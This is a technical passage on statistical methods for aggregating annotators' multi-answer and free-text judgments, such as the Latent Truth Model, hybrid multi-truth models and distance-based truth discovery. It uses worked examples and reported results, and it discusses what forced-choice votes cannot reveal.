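A tick multiplies the odds that an answer is acceptable by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). A missing tick multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. If the prior odds are even, we can compare the probability of the votes given an acceptable answer with their probability given an unacceptable one.

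If only annotator 1 ticks the answer:

- Acceptable: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162
- Unacceptable: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0475
- Probability that it is acceptable: 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.0475) = 0.77

If only annotator 3 ticks it:

- Acceptable: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042
- Unacceptable: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.4275
- Probability that it is acceptable: 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.4275) = 0.09

Both answers have one vote in three, so no voting threshold can separate them.

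If only annotator 2 ticks the answer, the probability that it is acceptable is 0.35. Annotator 2's tick is almost as informative as annotator 1's, but annotator 1 rarely misses an acceptable answer, so a missing tick from annotator 1 is strong evidence against it. If annotators 2 and 3 both tick the answer but annotator 1 does not, the probability rises to 0.55, which is still lower than when only annotator 1 ticks it.

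If half of all answers are acceptable, annotator 2's overall accuracy is 67.5%. A model that used only this number would multiply the odds that an answer is acceptable by 2.1 if annotator 2 ticked it, and divide them by 2.1 if not. That would give far too little weight to annotator 2's ticks and too much to the missing ones.

The calculation amounts to a weighted vote. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2022), in *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic*, derive the weight of an annotator with sensitivity $p$ and false positive rate $q$ (which is 1 − specificity):

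$$w = \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

If the prior odds are even, an answer is more likely acceptable than not when the weights of the annotators who ticked it add up to more than the sum of $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ over all annotators. The three annotators here have weights of 4.39, 2.54 and 0.85, and the threshold is 3.17. An answer therefore exceeds the threshold if annotator 1 ticks it or if annotators 2 and 3 both do.

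### The Latent Truth Model in full

In practice, we know neither the rates nor which answers are acceptable. LTM estimates both from the claims, using assumptions about how the claims arose.

It starts with a prior for each unknown rate, which is a Beta distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. A Beta$(a, b)$ prior has a mean of $a/(a+b)$ and works like imaginary earlier data with $a$ yeses and $b$ noes. The larger $a$ and $b$ are, the more real data it takes to move the estimate.

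The model assumes that the claims arise in these steps:

1. Each annotator $j$ gets a false positive rate $\phi^0_j$, drawn from Beta$(\alpha_{01}, \alpha_{00})$. The counts stand for unacceptable answers that the annotator ticked and did not tick.
2. Each annotator also gets a sensitivity $\phi^1_j$, drawn from Beta$(\alpha_{11}, \alpha_{10})$. The counts stand for acceptable answers ticked and not ticked.
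3. Each fact $f$ gets a prior probability of being true, $\theta_f$, drawn from Beta$(\beta_1, \beta_0)$. Its truth label $t_f$ is then 1 with probability $\theta_f$ and 0 otherwise.
4. Each annotator who makes a claim about the fact says yes with probability $\phi^1_j$ if $t_f = 1$, and with probability $\phi^0_j$ if $t_f = 0$.

We observe only the yeses and noes from step 4, so we have to infer the truth labels. Trying every combination of labels is impractical because $F$ facts have $2^F$ combinations. Zhao and colleagues therefore use *Gibbs sampling*, which starts from random labels and redraws them one at a time, each time treating all the other labels as correct.

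Given the other labels, we can learn an annotator's rates by counting. Let $n_{ji1}$ be the number of other facts with label $i$ to which annotator $j$ said yes, and $n_{ji0}$ the number to which $j$ said no. Adding these counts to a Beta prior gives another Beta distribution, whose mean is the probability of the next yes. This lets us integrate out the rates and sample only the labels:

$$P(t_f = i \mid \text{other labels, claims}) \;\propto\; \beta_i \prod_{j \in J_f} \frac{n_{j\,i\,o_{jf}} + \alpha_{i\,o_{jf}}}{n_{ji1} + n_{ji0} + \alpha_{i1} + \alpha_{i0}}$$

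Here $J_f$ is the set of annotators who made a claim about the fact, and $o_{jf}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ said yes and 0 if $j$ said no. We compute the right-hand side for $i = 1$ and $i = 0$, scale the results to add up to 1, and draw the new label with those probabilities.

For example, suppose annotator 1 has ticked 89 of the 98 other answers currently counted as acceptable, and 9 of the 90 currently counted as unacceptable. With prior counts of 1 and 1 for sensitivity, annotator 1's tick contributes a factor of (89 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 0.9 to the product for "acceptable". With prior counts of 1 and 9 for false positives, it contributes a factor of (9 + 1) / (90 + 10) = 0.1 to the product for "unacceptable". These are the same factors as in the calculation with known rates.

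After many rounds, LTM discards the early ones, which still depend on the random start, and averages each fact's label over a selection of the rest. That average is the probability that the fact is true, and LTM accepts the fact if the probability is at least 0.5.

The rates then have simple formulas:

$$\text{sensitivity}_j = \frac{E[n_{j11}] + \alpha_{11}}{E[n_{j11}] + E[n_{j10}] + \alpha_{11} + \alpha_{10}}$$

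$$\text{specificity}_j = \frac{E[n_{j00}] + \alpha_{00}}{E[n_{j00}] + E[n_{j01}] + \alpha_{00} + \alpha_{01}}$$

$E[n_{j11}]$ is the sum of the probabilities of the facts that annotator $j$ said yes to, and the other expected counts are calculated the same way. Suppose an annotator ticked two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and left out one with a probability of 0.6. The expected counts for sensitivity are 1.7 and 0.6, and with prior counts of 1 and 1 the estimate is 2.7 / 4.3 = 0.63. Dawid and Skene's M-step uses the same fractional counts but doesn't add prior counts.

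When new items arrive, we can keep the estimated rates and apply the three-annotator calculation without more sampling. Zhao and colleagues call this shortcut LTMinc.

### Results on books and films

Zhao and colleagues tested LTM on two collections of website data. The first has 48,153 claims by 879 booksellers about 2,420 book-author pairs, covering 1,263 books. The second has 108,873 claims by 12 film websites about 33,526 film-director pairs, covering 15,073 films. They made the film data harder by removing films that had only one listed director or appeared on only one website. In each collection, they checked the answers for 100 randomly chosen items by hand.

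| | Books: accuracy | Books: true authors accepted | Books: false authors accepted | Films: accuracy | Films: true directors accepted | Films: false directors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTM | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Majority vote | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.000 | 0.821 | 0.908 | 0.417 |
| 3-Estimates | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.133 |
| LTM without negative claims | 0.880 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

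LTM had the highest accuracy on both datasets. On the book data, majority vote missed co-authors because many booksellers list only the first author. On the film data, LTM found as many true directors as majority vote but accepted far fewer false ones. Another method, 3-Estimates, also uses negative claims but measures each source by a single accuracy number. It matched majority vote on books and came between majority vote and LTM on films, which suggests that LTM's second rate for each source is useful.

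Without negative claims, LTM accepted every answer, because each had support from at least one website and there was no evidence against any of them. In the book data, about 88% of the listed authors were correct, so accepting all of them gives an accuracy of 0.880. Majority vote has the same accuracy on books, but it makes the opposite mistake of rejecting correct authors.

The book result is less impressive than it looks. With about two authors per book, the 100 checked books contain roughly 200 book-author pairs, so an accuracy of 0.995 means about one mistake. Voting did about as well as LTM when an answer needed only about 20% of the votes, but finding that threshold would require some known answers. On films, the best voting threshold was about 40%, and LTM still did better.

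The estimated rates look plausible, though Zhao and colleagues had no independent measurements to compare them with. For directors, IMDB had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90. Fandango had 0.50 and 0.99, meaning that it missed more correct directors but listed fewer wrong ones. Fifty rounds of sampling were enough on the film data, and 100 rounds took about five seconds.

They also tested poor sources using artificial data, in which 20 simulated sources each judged all 10,000 facts. With an average specificity of 0.9, accuracy stayed close to 1 until average sensitivity fell below 0.6, and it dropped to about 0.5 when sensitivity reached 0.1. This drop is unavoidable because a source with those rates says yes to 10% of true facts and 10% of false ones, so its votes contain no information.

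Low specificity reduced accuracy more. With a sensitivity of 0.9, accuracy had already fallen to about 0.5 when specificity reached 0.3. These votes are still informative, because the sources vote yes on 90% of true facts and 70% of false ones. Someone who knew these rates could accept every fact with at least 17 yes votes from 20 sources and be right about 88% of the time. LTM probably did much worse because its prior assumes high specificity.

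### Why the prior matters

LTM needs that assumption because its likelihood, like that of Dawid and Skene's model, stays the same if we swap true and false throughout. The swap changes annotator 1's sensitivity and specificity from 0.9 to 0.1. The answer that only annotator 1 ticked then has a 0.23 probability of being true, instead of 0.77. Zhao and colleagues warn that without a suitable prior the model could flip every truth and still fit well.

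They therefore set the average specificity to 0.99. The prior counts are 10 false positives and 1,000 true negatives for the book data, and 100 and 10,000 for the film data. They say the counts need to be on the same scale as the number of facts to have an effect. For sensitivity, they use prior counts of 50 and 50, which favor neither high nor low values but pull estimates towards 0.5.

These are strong priors. The average bookseller made about 55 claims. If a seller listed 55 authors and every one was wrong, its estimated specificity would still be 1,000 / 1,065, or 0.94. On the book data, LTM's specificity estimates for most sellers therefore came largely from the priors. This worked because booksellers rarely invent authors.

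The same prior could cause errors when annotators tick too many answers. Suppose we keep the three annotators' sensitivities but wrongly assume that each has a specificity of 0.99. The answer that only annotator 3 ticked would then have a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.09. Real data would correct this slowly. If annotator 3 ticked 100 of 200 unacceptable answers, the book prior would still give a specificity estimate of 0.91, whereas prior counts of 1 and 9 would give 0.52. A weaker prior lets us learn more about each annotator but protects less against the swap.

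An independent test shows how much the settings matter. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) reimplemented 12 methods and ran LTM on a version of the book data with prior counts that summed to only 1 for each rate. Its accuracy was 0.889, compared with 0.866 for majority vote and 0.939 for TruthFinder, the best-known single-truth method. LTM found 98% of the true authors but had the lowest precision of all the methods (0.855). If their notation follows the original, their prior also leaned towards low specificity, so the test did not use LTM as its inventors recommend.

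Waguih and Berti-Équille's results also varied between runs, so they averaged over 100 runs for stable figures. The variation was greatest when the prior made sources likely to endorse false answers and miss true ones. Such a prior favors the swapped solution, so some runs may have reached it, although they do not examine this explanation.

### Independence, constant quality and adversaries

Like Dawid and Skene's model, LTM assumes that annotators err independently, so it counts copied ticks as separate evidence. Annotator 3's tick is weak evidence, but if ten people with annotator 3's rates tick an answer and annotators 1 and 2 do not, LTM gives the answer a probability of 0.67. If nine of the ten copied the first, the probability should still be 0.09, the same as with one such tick.

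*SmartMTD* (2017) presents a method for detecting copying between sources. Two sources may agree on true answers because both are right, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake, so many shared false answers suggest that one copied from the other. The method then gives suspected copiers less influence. Shared mistakes are less convincing evidence of copying among people, who can independently misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way. Their votes would still need less weight, even though nobody had copied.

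LTM also gives each annotator the same two rates on every item. Zhao and colleagues point out that IMDB might be accurate about horror films but not dramas, and suggest grouping items and estimating rates for each group. Wei, Zeng and Yin (2017), in *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, instead give each annotator a separate reliability for each label. That helps when every item has the same labels, such as a fixed set of music moods, but not when each prompt has new answers. It also leaves less data for each estimate. Their experiments used real music, emails and images but simulated annotators, so the results don't show how people behave.

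People's reliability can change with how sure they are. Someone who recognizes a bird in a photo ticks one species, but may tick four on the next photo to be safe. Allouche, Lang and Yger found in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) that giving more weight to responses with fewer ticks beat ordinary approval voting on three sets of image annotations. Each image in those sets had one right answer. When several answers can be acceptable, a long list of ticks may come from an unsure annotator or a thorough one.

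Finally, LTM assumes that few sources are adversaries whose data are mostly false. Besides adding bad answers, an adversary can make honest sources look more reliable than they are. Suppose an honest source has wrongly endorsed 5 of 50 false answers, a false positive rate of 10%. If an adversary adds 450 invented answers and the honest source endorses none of them, that rate drops to 1%, and the model gives the source's five mistakes much more weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest running LTM repeatedly and removing sources with very low specificity and precision each time.

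The same thing can happen without malice when a researcher writes the list of options. If the programming prompt came with 20 absurd suggestions, every annotator would reject them and score high on specificity, but that score would be a poor measure of how well they judge JavaScript. Specificity depends on how tempting the wrong answers are, so estimates from an easy list don't apply to a hard one.

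### From websites to people

LTM's main idea applies well to human feedback, since people also differ in whether they leave out good answers or accept bad ones, and the formulas are the same whether a tick comes from a person or a bookseller. Its rule of counting unticked answers as a "no" needs more care. A website that lists part of a cast has left the other names out, but a person may leave an answer unticked because it is unacceptable, because they never read that far down the list, or because they stopped after finding two good ones. LTM can account for habitual omissions as low sensitivity, but if people mainly skip the answers at the bottom, it would rate those answers too low.

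A human annotator may also rate only a few dozen items, whereas the 12 film websites made about 9,000 claims each. With less data per annotator, pooling information across annotators through the priors and choosing those priors sensibly both matter more. High specificity is a fair assumption for booksellers, who have little reason to list false authors, but paid annotators who click quickly may tick almost any answer.

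A book's authors can be checked against its cover, but there is no similar reference for which programming language a child should learn first. The votes have to stand in for what a careful annotator would endorse. If annotators apply different standards, LTM will still produce a sensitivity and a specificity for each of them, but these figures will partly measure whether the annotator shares the most common standard.

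The experiment closest to this situation is a football quiz by Allouche and colleagues. They showed 76 people 15 match photos and asked them to tick every team they could spot out of five. Each photo showed players from one or two teams. Participants scored a point when their ticks included every team in the photo, and those who had ticked fewer teams overall won ties. Only two people ticked everything, and most tended to tick exactly as many teams as the photo showed.

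Like LTM, their method estimates two rates per person, but it alternates between choosing the most likely set of teams for each photo and recalculating the rates. Instead of a strong prior, it relies on initial weights that favor people whose answers resemble everyone else's, on the assumption that experts give similar answers while others go wrong in different ways. These weights also steer the method away from the swapped solution, provided that the experts really are the ones who agree.

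Allouche and colleagues compared the method with a form of majority vote and with a rule that picks the most common combination of teams. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 74 participants, and the method with two rates per person beat both. It did better still when it used the fact that each photo showed one or two teams. This supports estimating reliability from human ticks, but the test was small, with only 75 pairs of photo and team, all of which had a definite answer.

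LTM had less of an advantage in a larger test. The SmartMTD paper used Wikipedia edits by 54,764 editors about the children of 2,579 people, and treated the latest edit as correct. LTM reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for voting and 0.91 for SmartMTD. On a version of the book data without the easier records, LTM scored 0.73, voting 0.72 and SmartMTD 0.79. Voting was at a disadvantage in both tests because it had to choose a whole list at once. If two sources list authors A and B and three list A and C, all five support author A, but this kind of voting counts only two votes for the first list and three for the second.

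LTM's one-point lead over a rival method that was at a disadvantage is therefore weak evidence in its favor. The Wikipedia data contained only about four claims per editor before the researchers removed duplicates, which is too few to estimate two rates for each person reliably. The latest edit may also be wrong. LTM's result on the original book data was nearly perfect, but those sources had much longer records, the prior suited them, and the answers could be checked against book covers.

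## Related answers, unknown numbers of answers and free text

Judging each answer separately, as LTM does, ignores useful evidence, such as how many answers an item probably has and which answers tend to go together. It also requires annotators to judge the same answers, which doesn't happen when they write their own.

### How many answers are there?

Li, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model*, ask what equipment ice hockey requires. The correct answers are a helmet and a stick. Annotator 1 lists both, annotator 2 lists a stick and boots, and annotator 3 lists a helmet and skis. Three methods give these probabilities that each answer is correct:

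| | Helmet and stick (each) | Boots and skis (each) |
|---|---|---|
| One-answer method | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| PrecRec, which judges each answer separately | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The one-answer method treats boots and skis as unlikely, but it has to split the remaining probability between the two correct answers, helmet and stick. PrecRec accepts all four, but the 0.54 for boots and skis is probably a slip. With even prior odds, the error rates that Li and colleagues assume give 0.63 for helmet and stick and 0.46 for boots and skis, so 0.54 is the probability that boots and skis are wrong. With the corrected figure, PrecRec would get all four right, though only narrowly.

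The hybrid model is more decisive because answers compete for a limited number of places. It imagines that an item has one slot for each correct answer, but annotators don't know how many slots there are. An annotator first judges whether another answer exists and, if so, fills the slot. Three numbers describe how well the annotator does this:

- *Precision* is the probability that a slot exists when the annotator gives an answer.
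- *Recall* is the probability that the annotator gives an answer when a slot exists.
- *Accuracy* is the probability that an answer given for a real slot is correct.

Precision and recall here depend only on how many answers the annotator gives, not on whether they are right. Suppose ice hockey requires three pieces of equipment and annotator 2 lists two, one of them correct. Annotator 2 then has a precision of 2/2, a recall of 2/3 and an accuracy of 1/2. For snowboarding, annotator 2 gives the only correct answer and scores 1 on all three measures. The averages over the two items are 1, 0.83 and 0.75 (the paper misprints the last as 0.87).

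The model then selects answers one at a time. At each step it either picks one of the remaining answers or stops, and the probabilities of these options add up to 1:

$$P(v \mid O) = \frac{L(v)}{\sum_{v' \notin O} L(v') + L(\text{stop})}, \qquad L(v) = \prod_{j \text{ gave } v} \frac{n A_j}{1 - A_j}$$

Here $O$ is the set of answers already selected, $A_j$ is annotator $j$'s accuracy and $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers. With $A = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, each annotator who gives an answer multiplies that answer's weight by 15. The helmet and the stick each have two supporters and so a weight of 225, while boots and skis each have a weight of 15.

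The weight of stopping depends on how many answers each annotator listed. Let $R$ be an annotator's recall and $Q$ the probability that they give an answer when no slot is left. Each annotator who listed more answers than the model has selected so far multiplies the weight by $Q/(R(1-A))$, and every other annotator multiplies it by $(1-Q)/(1-R)$. With $R = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.1$, these factors are 0.28 and 9. The weight also includes a prior, which can reflect facts such as people having two parents but varying numbers of children.

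| Already selected | Weight of stopping | Likeliest next step | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | Helmet or stick | 0.47 each |
| Helmet | 0.24 | Stick | 0.88 |
| Helmet and stick | 18,033 | Stop | 0.998 |

Stopping becomes very likely after two answers because all three annotators listed two. The order of selection doesn't matter, since the model adds up an answer's probability over every order. For example, the model can select the helmet first (0.47) or after the stick (0.47 × 0.88 = 0.41), and a few less likely orders bring the total to 0.92. Adding up all the orders takes exponential time, so Li and colleagues follow only the most probable one at each step. They prove that this puts the probability off by less than 1/6, and in this example it is 0.94 instead of 0.92.

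If we don't know the annotators' precision, recall and accuracy, we can start with the same values for everyone and alternate between estimating the answers and updating these values, much as EM does.

Li and colleagues compared the hybrid model with other methods on a version of the book data used to test LTM. Precision is the share of accepted authors who are correct, and recall is the share of correct authors whom the method accepts.

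| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.941 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| PrecRec | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.947 |
| LTM | 0.911 | 0.973 | 0.941 |
| One complete author list per book | 0.974 | 0.801 | 0.879 |
| One answer per book | 0.990 | 0.532 | 0.692 |

Allowing several answers clearly helps, but the hybrid model's one-point lead over PrecRec is small for a test on 100 books. The hybrid model also generally did best on artificial data, but Li and colleagues generated those data with the same kinds of error that their model assumes.

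For human feedback, the model makes sense only if the question lets annotators list every answer they know. Suppose ten annotators each suggest one first programming language for the ten-year-old, and six say Scratch and four say Python. With the same rates as before, the model picks Scratch first with a probability of 99.6%. Nobody listed a second answer, so the weight of stopping is now $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion before the prior, compared with about 50,000 for Python. The model therefore treats Scratch as the only acceptable answer. Re-estimating recall doesn't help, because everyone gave one answer, which is exactly how many the model estimates there are.

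### Answers that occur together

In a fixed set of labels, some combinations are more common than others. For example, quiet music is often sad. If annotators clearly agree that a piece is sad but are divided on whether it is quiet, their agreement that it is sad should count as evidence that it is quiet.

The obvious way to use such patterns is to estimate the probability of every combination. But six labels have 64 combinations, and 53 labels have about nine quadrillion. Wei and colleagues instead assume that items fall into a few clusters, each with its own probability for every label. Within a cluster, labels are independent. The probability that an item has the set of labels $z$ is then

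$$P(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{c=1}^{C} \tau_{kc}^{\,z_c} (1 - \tau_{kc})^{1 - z_c}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of items in cluster $k$, $\tau_{kc}$ is the probability that an item in that cluster has label $c$, and $z_c$ is 1 if the item has the label and 0 otherwise. This is a mixture of independent Bernoulli distributions, a Bernoulli distribution being the distribution of a single yes/no outcome.

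Evidence for one label can make another more probable, even when the labels are independent within each cluster. Suppose half of all pieces belong to a melancholy cluster, where 90% are quiet and 90% are sad. In the other half, 10% are quiet and 10% are sad. Before anyone votes, a piece has a 0.5 probability of being quiet. If we learn that it is sad, the probability that it belongs to the melancholy cluster rises to 0.9, and the probability that it is quiet rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the votes on "quiet" are slightly negative and halve its odds, its probability is 0.33 when judged separately and 0.69 when we know the piece is sad.

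Wei and colleagues give a similar example from their experiments, a piece of music that was relaxing, quiet and sad. Their simpler model, which treats labels as independent, gave "relaxing" and "sad" probabilities close to 1 but gave "quiet" only 0.06. The model with six clusters gave "quiet" 0.996, because it had learned that the three labels often occur together.

The inference alternates between estimating the items' labels, the clusters and the annotators' reliability. For each label, it combines the votes, weighted by reliability, with how common the label is in the clusters the item probably belongs to.

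Wei and colleagues tested the models on 593 pieces of music with six possible labels, 1,702 emails with 53 and 3,500 images with 33. The simulated annotators were right 85–99% of the time, 66–85%, or only by chance. In the main test, each item received three to six annotations on average. They report that the model with clusters improved accuracy by 10–30% over majority vote, but by only 1–6% over their model without clusters. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating reliability, which both models do. On the music data, using more than five clusters made little difference.

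The gain might be smaller with real annotators. The simulated ones made mistakes on each label independently, but a person who assumes that all quiet music is sad will make linked mistakes, which the model could learn as a real pattern. The model also makes unusual combinations harder to recognize. In the melancholy example, if we know that a piece is *not* sad, the same slightly negative votes give "quiet" a probability of only 0.10. For open-ended prompts, the main difficulty is that each prompt has different answers, so we can't learn from other prompts which answers go together.

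### Measuring the distance between free-text answers

People who write their own answers seldom write exactly the same thing. In *Modeling and Aggregation of Complex Annotations via Annotation Distances*, Braylan and Lease (2020) examined 561 English translations of 293 Urdu sentences. Only nine of the translations were identical to another. Counting votes is useless here, so they measured how far apart the answers were. Any score that compares an answer with a reference can serve as a distance. For translations, they used one minus GLEU, where GLEU measures how many words and short phrases two sentences share.

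One sentence in their data has three translations. Two of them say that Hamas and Israel should make peace or reconcile so that the bloodshed ends, and the third is garbled. The first two are 0.43 apart, while the garbled one is 0.86 and 0.88 away from them.

The simplest of the three methods picks the answer with the smallest average distance to the others. The averages are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.87, so it picks the first translation, whose average is less than 0.01 below the second's. The second method averages each annotator's distances over all items and always picks the answer from the annotator with the lowest average. The third, multidimensional annotation scaling (MAS), represents the answers to each item as points whose distances from each other match the measured ones. It places the unknown best answer at the center and estimates each answer's distance from the center, taking into account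 the annotator's general error and the item's difficulty.

On the translations, picking answers at random gave an average GLEU score of 0.185 against professional translations. The three methods scored 0.198, 0.216 and 0.217, and always choosing the best available answer would have scored 0.246. Few sentences had more than two translations. With only two, each is equally far from the other, so the choice has to depend on the annotators' record on other sentences. MAS did about as well as a specialized model at combining the passages people highlighted in medical abstracts. But on simulated grammatical analyses with many poor annotators, it scored 0.655, lower than random choice at 0.705. Adding some known correct answers raised its score to 0.756.

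GLEU measures how much wording two answers share, so it can place contradictory answers closer together than compatible ones. "Scratch is a good choice" and "Scratch is not a good choice" are 0.5 apart, while "Start with Scratch" and "Try coding using blocks" are 1 apart, the greatest possible distance, because they share no words. Braylan and Lease let whoever runs the task choose the distance measure, so developers could use one that compares meaning instead. But all three methods would still select one answer per item. Braylan and Lease acknowledge that MAS's assumption of a single best point may be inappropriate for some tasks, although they think it can still be useful.

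### Trusting annotators who are close to others

Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, explain mathematically why distance to other annotators can reveal reliability. Suppose each answer is a list of numbers, and annotator $j$'s answer is the truth plus an error $\varepsilon_j$. The squared distance between two annotators' answers is

$$\|\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k\|^2 = \|\varepsilon_j\|^2 + \|\varepsilon_k\|^2 - 2\langle \varepsilon_j, \varepsilon_k \rangle$$

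The last term measures whether the two errors point in the same direction. If annotators err independently, averaging over the other annotators gives the expected value

$$E[\pi_j] = f_j + \mu - 2\langle b_j, \bar{b} \rangle$$

where $\pi_j$ is annotator $j$'s average squared distance to the others, $f_j$ is their expected squared distance from the truth and $\mu$ is the average of $f$ over the population. The last term contains the annotator's average error $b_j$ and the population's average error $\bar{b}$. If the population has no bias, this term is zero, and an annotator's average distance to the others is their own error plus a constant.

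Good annotators give similar answers because they are all close to the truth, while bad annotators are wrong in different ways. Meir and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina principle, after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike. Their method estimates each annotator's error from the average distance between their answers and everyone else's, then gives more weight to annotators with smaller estimated errors. For answers that we can't combine, such as free text, it picks the answer from the annotator with the smallest estimated error.

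Meir, Amir and colleagues illustrate the idea in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation* with five simulated rankings of five items. To compare two rankings, they count the pairs of items that the rankings put in opposite orders.

| Annotator | Pairs in the wrong order | Average distance to the others, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
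| 5 | 4 | 3.25 |

The two worst annotators are also the furthest from the others. On nine real sets of rankings, weighting annotators this way never did noticeably worse than Borda, a standard points-based voting rule, with equal weights, although most improvements were small. MAS did worse than equal weights on six of the nine. In all nine sets, the items had a correct order, such as buildings ranked by height.

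The principle fails when many people make the same mistake. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, but nearly everyone answers A, C, B. Someone who answers B, A, C has one pair in the wrong order, and someone who answers C, B, A has all three wrong. Both differ from the common answer on two pairs, so they look equally reliable. Meir and colleagues also warn that people who submit similar answers, perhaps deliberately, can increase their own weight.

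### Two clusters of acceptable answers

The theory assumes that each question has a single correct answer. Suppose ten annotators write their own suggestions for the ten-year-old. Six recommend a block-based language, such as Scratch, and three recommend a simple text-based language, such as Python. All nine are acceptable. The tenth annotator writes "any language is fine", which is unhelpful. Let the distance between two answers be 0.2 if they recommend the same kind of language and 0.9 if one recommends blocks and the other text. The vague answer is slightly similar to all the others, so its distance to each is 0.6.

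An annotator who recommends blocks has an average distance of (5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 9 = 0.48. The table also shows the averages for the other annotators, and the results of grouping similar answers first and measuring distances only within each group.

| Annotators | Average distance to all others | Average distance within own group |
|---|---|---|
| Six who recommend blocks | 0.48 | 0.20 |
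| Three who recommend text | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| One with a vague answer | 0.60 | No one to compare with |

Without grouping, the vague annotator appears more reliable than the three who gave good advice, because the method penalizes those three for being far from an equally good answer. Adding more annotators in the same proportions would not help.

The effect on reliability estimates is smaller if people don't always fall into the same cluster. If the nine careful annotators switched sides from prompt to prompt, keeping the split at six to three, each would average 0.56 in the long run, slightly better than the vague annotator's 0.60. But the method would still choose one answer per prompt and discard the other. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) say that many equally valid responses can be a reason not to aggregate at all, since aggregation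 keeps only the response estimated to be best.

Clustering first would fix the unfair comparison. The careful annotators would all have the same average distance, and both recommendations would remain as separate answers. Developers could then have annotators judge one example from each cluster and apply LTM to those judgments.

Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, also use groups, but to calculate an annotator's average similarity to others separately for each type of label the annotator gives. Suppose labels A and B are equally common. Half of the annotators always recognize A but get B right only half the time, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone is right 75% of the time and has the same average similarity to the others, so a single average doesn't distinguish the two groups. But if someone who always recognizes A answers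 B, the answer must be correct. If someone who often mistakes A for B answers B, it is correct only two thirds of the time. Using separate averages improves the reliability estimates, but the method still assumes one true answer per item, so it would not help the three who recommended Python.

A language model could cluster the answers by comparing each pair and grouping those that make the same recommendation, even if they share no words. But the result would depend on how broadly the instructions define "the same". ScratchJr and Scratch are different programs, but both use blocks. Counting them together gives the block-based answer more support, while separating them could make each look like a minority view. The pairwise judgments may also conflict. A model might match "ScratchJr" with "a language with blocks", and "a language with blocks" with "Scratch", but not "ScratchJr" with "Scratch".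 Someone would then need a rule for deciding whether to group all three.

Even a perfect grouping would not show which clusters contain acceptable answers. A cluster of three could contain good advice or a common misunderstanding. The vague answer ends up in a cluster of its own, but so would an excellent suggestion that nobody else had thought of.

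## What votes cannot show, and what to ask instead

The methods described so far are designed to extract more information from the answers annotators have already given. No method can recover information that those answers don't contain, and a forced choice leaves out a great deal.

### Three situations, one set of votes

Suppose many annotators each choose one first programming language for the ten-year-old, and 60% pick Scratch and 40% Python. The three situations from the opening section could each produce this split:

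- *Error:* only Scratch is acceptable, and each annotator has a 40% chance of picking Python by mistake.
- *Several acceptable answers:* everyone accepts both languages but leans slightly towards Scratch, and so picks it with a probability of 0.6.
- *Different standards:* 60% of annotators accept only Scratch, and 40% accept only Python.

In all three, an annotator drawn at random picks Scratch with a probability of 0.6. If $n$ annotators vote independently, the probability that $k$ of them pick Scratch is

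$$P(k \mid \text{situation}) = \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every situation. Bayes' rule compares two situations by multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities. That ratio is always 1, so the votes don't change the odds. A thousand votes would let us estimate the share for Scratch to within about three percentage points, but they would give no evidence about which situation we are in. If a method reaches a conclusion about that from these votes, the conclusion comes from its assumptions. Dawid and Skene's model, for example, treats disagreement as error because it allows no other explanation.

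The proof covers only one forced choice per annotator on one item. To tell the situations apart, we need an observation that is more likely in one than in another. The table compares four candidates.

| Further observation | Error | Several acceptable answers | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response sets | 60% tick only Scratch, 40% only Python | Everyone ticks both | 60% tick only Scratch, 40% only Python |
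| The same forced choice a month later | 52% repeat their choice | 52% repeat their choice | Nearly everyone repeats their choice |
| Choices on many other items | Annotators also get items with clear answers wrong, the careless ones most often | No pattern beyond personal taste | The same people side together whenever ease of use competes with long-term value |
| A second look at the reasons given | People who picked Python take it back | Everyone endorses the reasons for both | People stand by their own reason and reject the other side's |

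Response sets show whether people accept both answers, but not whether a disagreement comes from error or from different standards. Asking the same annotators again can distinguish the two. An annotator who chooses at random each time, with 60–40 odds, has a 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 chance of making the same choice twice, whereas one who accepts only Python should choose it every time. This works only if mistakes are random. An annotator who misreads the prompt the same way twice will repeat the mistake, and one with a slight but steady preference for Python will repeat that choice too.

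Annotators' choices on other items can separate all three situations, and developers often already have this data. Models that find groups of annotators rely on it, but the patterns emerge only over many items. A second look at the reasons can separate all three on a single item, but it takes the most work. Developers can reduce that work by collecting response sets first and asking for reasons only where people's sets conflict.

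### From response sets to forced choices

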